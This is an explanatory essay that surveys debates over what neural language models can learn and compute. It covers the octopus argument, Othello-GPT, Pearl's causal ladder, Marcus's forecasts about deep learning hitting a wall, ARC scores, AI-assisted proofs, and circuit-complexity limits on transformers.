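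For children, the question is still open, and the evidence modestly favors some innate advantage. No network in these tests matched children on every test after training on a similar number of words. But that advantage need not be knowledge of grammar, since children also hear intonation and take part in conversations, and they may be better learners in general. (Sight can't be essential, since blind children learn to speak too.) If innate grammar were the missing ingredient, building some in should help a great deal. Yang and colleagues tried this by training a transformer to pay attention to words according to their grammatical connections. It improved on general tests of grammar, and on questions and reflexives, but not on islands. A general-purpose network that matched a five-year-old after 30 million words would be strong evidence against Chomsky, but nobody has built one yet.

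## Can a system trained on text learn meaning and causes?

A network can learn to form grammatical questions without knowing what the questions are about. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, accepted that language models learn a good deal of grammar from text, but argued that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". The computer scientist Judea Pearl thought that a machine could not learn about causes from passively collected data. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thought that a machine could not learn basic facts about physical objects from text. Each argument assumes something about what the training data leaves out.

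### An octopus on the line

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it spots patterns well enough to learn to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it plausibly replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what the words refer to. GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

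"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone, however much text it has. The paper defines meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to convey, which is usually about something outside language. It argues that this relation can't be learned from text because text contains only the expressions.

Bender and Koller made the same point about computer code. They imagined a language model that trains on all the Java programs on GitHub, without ever seeing one run, and then has to give the output of a new program. They admitted that this seems unfair, but said that was the point, since the training data lacks the necessary information. They also acknowledged a gap in the example, because programmers publish tests alongside their code, and a test might state that double(7) should equal 14. They answered that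 a learner could use such tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

That answer underestimates what prediction involves. A language model has to predict the 14 like any other token, and it will do so more reliably if it works out what the code does. Nobody has to tell it that the line is a test. Ordinary text also contains questions with their answers and plans with their results. The argument therefore depends on the premise that a network can predict text well without modelling what the text describes, and researchers can test that.

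### Othello without a board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested this with the game of Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A player has to know the current colours of the discs to know which moves are legal.

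Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million randomly generated games of Othello. Each game was a list of squares, and the network had to predict the next one. It was not given the rules or the layout of the board. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy after removing every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was 0.02%.

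They then looked inside the network with probes, which are small, separate classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. The probes classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% when applied to an untrained network.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square altered, then checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. Over 1,000 cases, the new predictions averaged 0.12 errors when judged by the altered board, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The method worked even for positions that no legal game can reach. This is good evidence that the network uses an internal board to choose its moves.

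*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found a simpler code for the board. When probes labeled squares "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, a weighted sum of activations was enough to read most squares. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello. With all the random games, every model's error rate was below 0.1% for a single move and between 2.8% and 6.2% for two moves in a row. With about 140,000 games by human players, the two-move error rate was between 21.9% and 37.2%, so the models needed a lot of data.

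Yuan and Søgaard call their results a counterexample to Bender and Koller. The results do refute the idea that a network trained on prediction can learn only surface patterns. But a list of Othello moves fully determines the board, while text describes the world incompletely and sometimes falsely. Bender and Koller had also allowed that a network might learn hidden structure from form, but they would not call it meaning unless it connected to something outside language.

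They made the testable claim that the octopus could not pick out the thing a word refers to from a set of physical objects. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), language models' representations of words can be mapped onto vision models' representations of images precisely enough to retrieve the right visual concepts. This could work because the relations between words resemble the relations between images. For example, "coconut" may be close to "mango" and far from "rope" in both, and such patterns help match images to words. The mapping still requires images, so text alone does not let a system recognise a coconut, but it does seem to contain much of what a system needs to learn to do so.

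### Pearl's three levels

Pearl set out his argument in 2018 in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. He sorts questions into three levels, which he also calls the ladder of causation:

1. Association is about what seeing one thing tells us about another, such as what a symptom tells a doctor about a disease.
2. Intervention is about what will happen if we do something, such as banning cigarettes.
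3. Counterfactuals are about what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether Kennedy would be alive if Oswald had not shot him.

Information from one level cannot answer questions at a higher one. Suppose 200 people answer a survey. Of the 100 who take a certain vitamin, 80 are healthy, and of the 100 who don't, 20 are healthy. One explanation is that the vitamin works, raising a person's chance of being healthy from 20% to 80%. Another is that it does nothing, but healthy people are more likely to take it. In that case, half of all people would be healthy with or without the vitamin, and 80% of healthy people take it, compared with 20% of unhealthy people.

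| | The vitamin causes health | Health causes vitamin-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy among those who take it | 80% | 80% |
| Healthy among those who don't | 20% | 20% |
| Healthy if everyone had to take it | 80% | 50% |

A larger survey would not help, because both explanations predict the same answers from any number of people. In Pearl's notation, they give the same value for P(healthy | vitamin), the probability of health given that we see someone take the vitamin, but different values for P(healthy | do(vitamin)), the probability given that we make someone take it.

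An experiment that gave the vitamin to people at random would settle this. But even if it showed that the vitamin works, we still would not know how many of the healthy people who took it would have been healthy anyway. Suppose the vitamin helps 60% of people, 20% are healthy with or without it, and 20% are unhealthy either way. Then a quarter of the healthy takers would have been healthy without it. If the vitamin instead helps 80% of people and harms the other 20%, none of the healthy takers would have been healthy without it. In both cases, the experiment would find that 80% of people who took the vitamin were healthy, compared with 20% of those who didn't.

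Pearl concluded that machine learning, which fits a function to data, was stuck at the level of association. Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) quotes him saying that deep learning's achievements "amount to just curve fitting". He also called it "a mathematical fact, not opinion" that associations are insufficient.

### Experiments on paper

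The mathematics is correct, but it applies only to a system that learns from observations alone, such as survey data. Text also contains reports of interventions and their results, for example "We gave the vitamin to half the volunteers at random, and it made no difference". Histories, court judgments and accident reports discuss what would have happened otherwise.

After trying ChatGPT, Pearl said that the restrictions of his ladder of causation "do not hold anymore because the data is text", in an interview with his co-author Dana Mackenzie, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (2023). He had described a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot at a captain's signal and either shot is enough to kill, and asked ChatGPT whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had held his fire. It first replied that shooting people is dangerous, but after more prompting it gave an answer that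 Pearl graded A+. He still thought it had no causal model of its own, and expected that it would have to start from scratch on a problem with the same structure about, for example, inoculations.

Pearl seems to have kept most of his original view. According to a summary of his interview on the Making Sense podcast, *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), the ladder of causation sets mathematical limits on language models that more data and computing power cannot remove. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) similarly attributes models' trouble with counterfactual questions to training only on factual, observational data. But Wu and Yu argue in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* that models such as GPT-4 refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, though his theory of causation remains valuable.

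Wu and Yu are right about the criticism as Pearl stated it in 2018. The theorem does support the narrower claim that neither a language model nor a human scientist can tell from the same text which of two causal explanations is correct if everything people have written leaves both open and nobody has run the relevant experiment.

### Testing causal reasoning

The best-known test is CLadder, a set of about 10,000 questions that covers Pearl's three levels. A question might describe a drug and say that age affects both who takes it and who recovers. Among the young, 90% recover with the drug and 80% without it. Among the old, the figures are 50% and 40%. Half the patients are young, but 80% of those who take the drug are young. Overall, 82% of those who take the drug recover, compared with 48% of those who don't, a difference of 34 percentage points. Most of that difference comes from age,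 and the drug itself raises the recovery rate by only 10 points.

*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) explains that some of CLadder's stories contradict common sense or use nonsense words so that a model can't answer from memory. The answers are yes or no, so guessing would score about 50%. In that early work, GPT-4 scored about 62%, and 70.4% when the researchers guided it through the steps. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested newer models on freshly generated questions of the same kind.

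| Type of question | Level | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common an outcome is | Association | 49.4% | 74.9% |
| Whether two things go together | Association | 53.0% | 66.6% |
| Average effect of a treatment | Intervention | 74.9% | 94.2% |
| Effect on those who had the treatment | Counterfactual | 63.9% | 82.4% |
| What would have happened under fixed rules | Counterfactual | 52.1% | 62.2% |
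| All ten types | | 55.5% | 76.3% |

GPT-5.2 scored higher on the effects of treatments than on simple associations, so its scores do not follow the order of Pearl's levels. It also applied the same kind of causal calculation to many different stories, which Pearl had doubted ChatGPT could do. But it scored 50.7%, no better than guessing, on collider bias, a misleading association created by how the cases were selected. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.2, so these scores are not an upper limit.

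*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that the questions in such tests supply both the causal relations and the numbers, so a model only has to carry out the reasoning. In *METER* (2026), a set of 4,145 passages, models have to find the causal relations themselves, but the passage still contains them. Discovering an unknown cause is harder. In 2018 Pearl said the next step was a robot scientist that plans experiments and answers open scientific questions.

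People make causal mistakes too, so they are a useful comparison. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) gave the same problems to people and to four models. The models' judgments followed the human ones to a considerable degree, though GPT-4o tended to treat causes as if they always produced their effects.

### An object on a table

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that a system trained on text can't learn facts too obvious for anyone to write down. In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves when someone pushes the table. He believed that no text in the world explains this, and that even a "GPT 5000" trained on text would therefore never learn it.

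LeCun compared training on text with earlier attempts to create common sense by writing down every known fact. This comparison assumes that a model can learn only what some text states. But a language model can also learn from what writers take for granted. Suppose a waiter in a story wheels a trolley into the next room and pours tea from the pot on it. The waiter can pour the tea there only if the pot moved with the trolley. The general rule that objects on a trolley move with it would help a model predict many such stories, even if none of them states it.

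Current chatbots easily answer LeCun's question, so his prediction was wrong. But a correct answer is weak evidence of physical understanding, because the chatbots may have been trained on the interview transcript, which contains both the question and the answer.

His broader view is harder to dismiss. He thinks that text holds only a tiny part of what a machine needs to know about the world and that machines would learn better from video. (Hubert Dreyfus had argued much earlier, against symbolic AI, that common sense depends on having a body.) In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun says that current systems do not come close to animals or humans in understanding the physical world and planning. He thinks they lack a good world model, which would predict the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. The trouble with counting objects that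 the International AI Safety Report described in February 2026 fits this view, but it does not show that text is the cause, since a model can also fail at such a task because it processes images poorly.

### Performance and understanding

Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, but this doesn't clearly refute the prediction, because developers also train them on human ratings, the results of running programs and often images. Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems that learn only by predicting text, and said it doesn't apply once the training data includes more than form. So the argument was a poor guide to what chatbots would do, even if it is true of the systems it describes.

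Bender and Koller also named a possible result that would seem to contradict their argument. Some programs learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. If these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, the two wrote, accurate translation might turn out not to require understanding. A skeptic who concludes after every success that the task did not require understanding is no longer predicting what machines can do.

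The remaining claim is about the word "meaning". *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds the octopus argument convincing under some common definitions of the word but not all. If meaning is a relation between language and an external reality, a system that deals only with language has no access to it. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) likewise notes that such systems fail to understand by definition. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) rejects the conclusion and holds that a language model can in principle master language much as a person does.

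The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model's representations can carry something like sense, even if they lack reference. Higher test scores would not show whether understanding requires sense or reference.

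Pearl's remark that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own is different because it is about what happens inside the network. Researchers could look for such a model the way Li and colleagues looked for the Othello board, by reading the activations, changing them and checking whether the answers change to match.

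## Did deep learning hit the wall its critics announced?

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. In January 2018, Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning* that the method, already good at recognising images and speech, "may well be approaching a wall". His ten reasons included earlier critics' complaints about systematicity, grammar and causation. Four years later he used the word "wall" in the title of an essay, which became one of the skeptics' best-known forecasts. Networks have improved enormously since then, but Marcus maintains that events have proved him right. He and his opponents often argue about different claims.

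### Ten limits

Marcus argued that deep learning needed too much data and transferred little of what it learned to new situations. He said it had no natural way to represent the nested structure of sentences and struggled to infer what a text left unsaid. In his view, it was also opaque, made little use of existing knowledge and could not inherently tell causation from correlation. He added that it assumed a stable world, gave answers that nobody could fully trust, and was hard to build dependable products with.

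Gary Marcus's "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" (2018) lists ten problems with deep learning. Nine of the ten headings include the words "thus far", so most of the list describes the systems of the time and sets no limit on later ones. The description was fair. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had tested sixteen networks that answered questions about short passages. When they added irrelevant sentences to the passages, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%.

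Marcus made a bolder claim about common sense. He asked whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. He wrote that such problems "essentially lie outside the scope of what deep learning is appropriate for" and would require entirely different tools alongside deep learning. Today's chatbots, which are deep networks, answer these questions easily.

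Marcus made this mistake because he pictured deep learning mainly as a way of sorting inputs into categories, with people supplying labelled examples for each task. Such examples cannot be used to teach a system how to get a rope out of a bicycle's spokes. But a language model can be trained without these labels, because the next token of any text serves as the correct answer. Marcus did consider a similar idea, training on video by predicting the next frame, but he did not think it brought deep learning closer to open-ended inference.

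He also proposed challenges for future systems, including answering eighth-grade science questions and, for robots, assembling tents or IKEA shelves from instructions. Less than two years later, in September 2019, the Allen Institute for AI reported that its program Aristo, which relied on language models, had correctly answered over 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on New York's eighth-grade science exam.

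### The scaling laws

By 2022 the argument had moved to scaling, which means making a model better by increasing its size, its data and its computation. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had measured how much this helps. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 if the model was certain and right, and about 2.3 if it gave the correct token a probability of 10%. With plenty of training text, the average loss followed the formula

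*L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076,

where *N* is the number of weights, leaving out those that only encode tokens and their positions. For 1.5 billion weights the formula gives a loss of 2.30, and for 3 billion it gives 2.19. Roughly speaking, the larger model gives the correct token a probability of 11% instead of 10%. Each doubling multiplies the loss by 0.95, so halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many weights. Similar formulas held for data and computation.

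The scaling laws never predicted steady returns. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes their small exponents as diminishing returns, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the curve must eventually flatten. But the improvement was predictable over a more than millionfold range, and they saw no sign of it ending at their largest models.

Marcus attacked the optimism about these laws in a Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). Two of his points still stand. The laws are observations that may stop holding, like Moore's law about the number of transistors on a chip. They also measure how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person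 drinks the mixture and dies.

Marcus was wrong about the timing. He wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", because models even larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. OpenAI was demonstrating GPT-4 by August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Marcus later counted it as a huge advance.

However, the essay does not predict that AI will stop improving. Marcus wanted researchers to combine networks with symbol manipulation, and because some had begun to, he wrote that he felt some optimism about AI for the first time in 40 years. The essay's title suggests a much stronger claim, that deep learning itself was about to stall. Marcus conceded in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024) that he would soften the title slightly. In late 2025, he described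 his target in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* as the belief that larger language models would become generally intelligent through scaling alone.

### Pinker's gadgets

In June 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated the same question in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making blunders like GPT-3's. He thought a huge training set could at best make up for the lack of a model of the world. He admitted that his intuitions about what networks could do had already proved wrong.

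Pinker also thought that "general intelligence" was a meaningless goal. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so in his view there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He expected "just better and better gadgets".

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence, but said that a computer simulating Einstein's brain at a thousand times its normal speed would count as superintelligent by almost anyone's standard. Pinker replied that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially, and that physics would still have to wait for experiments. Aaronson answered that even at normal speed, the simulation would have Einstein's talent for finding the right theories.

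Pinker's reply about experiments is a good argument against an overnight revolution in physics, but it does not show that such a machine would be a gadget. He also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show how well it could imitate one, and he blamed the lack of any way to represent intentions. That account of existing systems was soon out of date, since people now use chatbots for both tasks.

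Aaronson expected to know much more by the end of the decade, including whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs. They did so years before then. When Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Aaronson (2026) jokingly used a well-known insult for language models in the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. At dinner the evening before, someone had asked him whether such a proof was still several years away, and he had advised against being sure.

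### Coloured grids

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, also thought in 2017 that deep learning had reached diminishing returns in vision and speech. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of puzzles meant to test reasoning rather than memory. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid is made from the first by a rule, such as filling all enclosed areas with yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old solutions should help little.

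A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger attempted it with a program that contains no neural network, then combined it with the best neural entry from the 2025 ARC contest.

| Date | System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | about 5% |
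| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, preview version | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation |
| March 2025 | Reasoning models of the time | ARC-AGI-2 | below 10% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | 54.2% |
| February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% |
| 2026 | Case and Danger's symbolic program | ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | 13.33% |
| 2026 | The same program with a neural network | ARC-AGI-2, contest hardware | 31.53% |

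Four years of larger models barely raised the score on these puzzles. It jumped with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to produce a long chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps that a model writes out and then reads before it answers. Marcus was therefore right that scaling the old method would not be enough for puzzles like these. But the addition that worked was more training of a neural network, and it overcame the limit within a few years.

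Lovely (2026), in *Why Deep Learning Hasn’t Hit a Wall*, explains why both sides can point to evidence. He counts three times when the press declared that deep learning had hit a wall, first after Marcus's essay, then in late 2024 when larger models seemed to bring smaller gains, and again in 2025 when GPT-5 disappointed people. Any one method improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, but researchers meanwhile move on to another method, so the field keeps improving. The 2024 reports, for example, appeared around the same time as the first reasoning models. Lovely adds that this progress cannot go on forever and that nobody knows when it will end.

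### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reported a limit on reasoning models. The researchers used puzzles they could make harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

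Reasoning models beat ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty. On puzzles above a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle did not help.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with the model Claude Opus and later described as partly a joke. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the Apple study have no solution, and the models had lost marks for failing to solve them. Lawsen also pointed out that the full list of moves for a Tower of Hanoi with many discs can exceed a model's output limit. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models wrote a correct one for fifteen discs.

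The objection about river crossings is right. The one about length explains only part of the result, because accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi was already falling at around eight discs, which take just 255 moves. But a collapse to zero accuracy doesn't show that a model isn't reasoning. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 1,023 moves without a mistake only about 36% of the time, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Many people who understand the puzzle would also slip somewhere in a thousand moves. The Apple study is better evidence that the models were unreliable over long tasks than that their thinking was an illusion.

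### From proofs to other work

AI made extraordinary progress in mathematics in 2026. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) lists an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős that AI disproved in May, and a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow that OpenAI released in September. OpenAI published 377 more results in October, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved in November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

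De Toffoli and Duede object that such proofs give people no understanding. The Riemann proof is hard to read. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first put the written version at over 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. The objection about understanding is a reasonable complaint about the proof's value to mathematicians, but it doesn't make the proof less correct.

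Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and then compared it to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and led to little else. He made the comparison mainly because Alpöge, a gifted mathematician, had guided Claude for months, and because the two could rely on tools that medicine and business lack, namely the proof checker Lean and a library of over two million lines of mathematics written for it.

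The guidance mattered for this proof, but models don't always need it. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Marcus's doubt about other fields is more serious. Yudkowsky, in the post that Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that a definite test can check. Lovely likewise links rapid progress in technical fields to training that rewards concrete results, such as a solved maths problem or a repaired program. Such tasks already extend far beyond Deep Blue's chess, but there is less reason to expect the same progress in work that is hard to test, such as negotiating a contract.

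The complaint about reliability has held up better. The International AI Safety Report found counting failures in February 2026, for example, and an assistant that can prove a theorem but miscounts objects still needs someone to check its work.

### Marcus marks his own forecasts

In 2024 Marcus went through the Nautilus essay line by line and marked nearly everything as still true or still open. Many of the lines were descriptions of AI in 2022 rather than predictions. He also marked some lines generously. For example, he wrote that driverless cars still had no commercial rollout, although Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco.

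Marcus's forecasts for single years are easier to check. At the end of 2025 he counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for the year as correct. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) had not arrived, GPT-5 had disappointed, agents were unreliable and few AI companies made a profit. He deserves credit for the AGI prediction, since Elon Musk and others had forecast the opposite. But predictions that something dramatic won't happen within twelve months are usually correct, so a good record of them is little evidence about what networks can never do.

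One of the seventeen used a list of ten tasks from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The bet runs until the end of 2027, and the tasks include writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The table lists this forecast with others from both sides of the debate.

| Claim | What would count as failure | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: deep learning will do better than radiologists within five years | Hospitals still depend on radiologists in 2021 | Failed |
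| Marcus, 2018: common-sense questions need other tools besides deep learning | A deep network answers them | Failed |
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning may already be near diminishing returns | A much better model soon afterwards | Failed within about a year, with GPT-4 |
| Marcus, 2022: scaling alone will not produce general intelligence | A model matches people across the board after growing larger, with no new methods | Not refuted, but developers have added new methods, so nobody is running the test |
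| Pinker, 2022: larger models will probably keep making silly blunders | Models stop failing questions that people find easy | Still right in February 2026, when models could fail to count objects |
| Aaronson, 2022: by 2030 we will know much more about whether language models can produce original proofs | The question is no clearer in 2030 | Settled by 2026: they can |
| Marcus, for 2025: no system will complete more than four of the ten tasks in the Brundage bet | A system completes five | Correct by his own count |
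| Marcus, for 2026 and 2027: no AGI | A system does nearly all intellectual work as well as people | Open until the end of 2027 |

Marcus has admitted some errors. In early 2025 he wrote in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that his essay had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, might work, though he noted that it still invented figures. In November 2026 he conceded in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that the high valuations of AI companies had lasted much longer than he expected. By then his case rested mostly on cost, profits and reliability. Those are real problems, but a company can lose money even when its model is very capable.

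### Are today's systems hybrids?

Marcus also argued in his defence that developers had ended up taking his advice. He pointed out that DeepSeek had trained its reasoning model R1 partly with hand-written rules that checked its answers, and he called this a win for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods. By the same standard, a chatbot that writes and runs code is also neurosymbolic, as is Claude working with Lean.

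Marcus used the same definition from the start, but it was very broad. In the Nautilus essay it already covered AlphaGo, which combined networks with a search through possible moves, and AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It is hard to think of a useful AI product without any hand-written rules, because every network runs inside ordinary software. The essay even said that the lists of numbers networks use to represent words look remarkably like symbols. Marcus took networks' success with the help of tools as confirmation of his argument, but their stalling would have confirmed it too.

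Marcus's 2018 proposal was more specific and could be tested. He wrote that deep learning excels at perceptual classification and symbolic systems at inference and abstraction, so the two should work together. The work was divided differently in the Riemann proof, where a neural network, Claude, did most of the inference. Claude worked out the argument with Alpöge's guidance, and Lean checked whether the steps followed.

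Another way to test the claim is to remove the symbolic part. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems that worked in formal languages such as Lean reached the silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but needed up to three days for some problems. In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard with language models that wrote proofs in ordinary English, within the contest's time limit and without Lean. A network can evidently reason at that level without a symbolic system doing the reasoning for it.

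Marcus could reply that rules for checking answers may have helped to train those models. If so, symbols would be useful for teaching a network to reason, but that is a weaker claim than the one he made in 2018. His practical advice is easier to defend. Symbolic tools are most valuable where a model's own answers are least reliable. Case and Danger's symbolic program cost only $0.000035 per puzzle, and a proof that passes Lean's check is far more trustworthy than an unchecked proof from a model.

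## What do theorems say transformers cannot compute, and why do deployed models often do it anyway?

Marcus had no proof that deep learning would hit a wall, but theorists have proved limits on the transformer. One proof implies that, if a widely believed conjecture is true, a transformer that has to answer immediately cannot keep track of five cups through arbitrarily long series of swaps. Yet a language model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which involves keeping track of much more information.

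### Circuits of fixed depth

The theorems compare transformers with circuits. A circuit consists of units called gates, connected without loops. Each gate takes in zeros and ones, from the input or from earlier gates, and outputs a 0 or a 1. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1, like a perceptron whose weights are all equal. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes with unlimited parallel hardware.

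A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a task whose inputs vary in length needs a separate circuit for each length. The class TC0 contains the yes-or-no tasks that threshold circuits can do within a fixed depth limit, however long the input. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*³.

Parity, which perceptrons with small features cannot compute, is in TC0. For four bits, the first layer needs four gates, which check whether the string contains at least one 1, fewer than two, at least three, and fewer than four. The output gate fires, meaning "odd", if at least three of these checks succeed. The string 1101 has three 1s, so the first, third and fourth checks succeed and the circuit answers "odd". For 1100, only the first and fourth succeed, so it answers "even". A longer string needs more checks, but two layers are always enough.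 Multiplying whole numbers and finding the median of a list are also in TC0.

### A transformer as a circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that transformers cannot compute anything outside this class if they answer at once. The proof assumes that each activation has *c* log *n* bits of precision, where *n* is the number of tokens in the input and *c* is a constant. For 1,000 tokens, log *n* is about 10, and doubling the input adds only 1. An activation can therefore store a position in the text, but not the whole text. The assumption is generous, because the precision of real models does not grow with the length of the input.

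The proof replaces each part of the transformer with threshold gates:

1. A calculation on 10 bits has only 1,024 possible inputs. A circuit can have a gate for each of them and look up the result, as in a table. In general, *c* log *n* bits have *n*^*c* possible values, so the table stays within the permitted size, and its depth is only 3.
2. Each relevance score in self-attention depends on just two activations, so the circuit can look up all the scores at the same time.
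3. Self-attention then adds up information from all the tokens, weighted by these scores. Threshold circuits can add *n* numbers of this precision without getting deeper as *n* grows.
4. The rest of the layer processes each token separately, which again takes only a table.

If adding the numbers takes a circuit of depth *a*, a transformer with *d* layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2*a*)*d*. With *a* = 5 and 100 layers, the depth would be 1,903, regardless of the text's length.

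Developers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because a transformer processes all the tokens in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that if every equally parallel design has similar limits, this may be an "inherent weakness of the scaling paradigm". *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) fits this idea. It proves that common state-space models, a rival design meant to carry a running state from token to token, are also confined to TC0. Recurrent networks, which read one token after another, escape the limit but are slow to train. The trade-off may not be strict, since the same paper describes a modified state-space model that can learn to track five objects.

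### Five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Someone swaps two cups at a time, *n* times, and the task is to give the final order. Counting how often each swap occurs is not enough, because the sequence of swaps matters. Swapping the first and second cups and then the second and third turns ABCDE into BCADE, but making the same two swaps in reverse order gives CABDE.

Most people would update the order after each swap, which takes *n* steps in a row for *n* swaps. It is faster to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps and about twenty for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, but a given transformer has a fixed number of layers.

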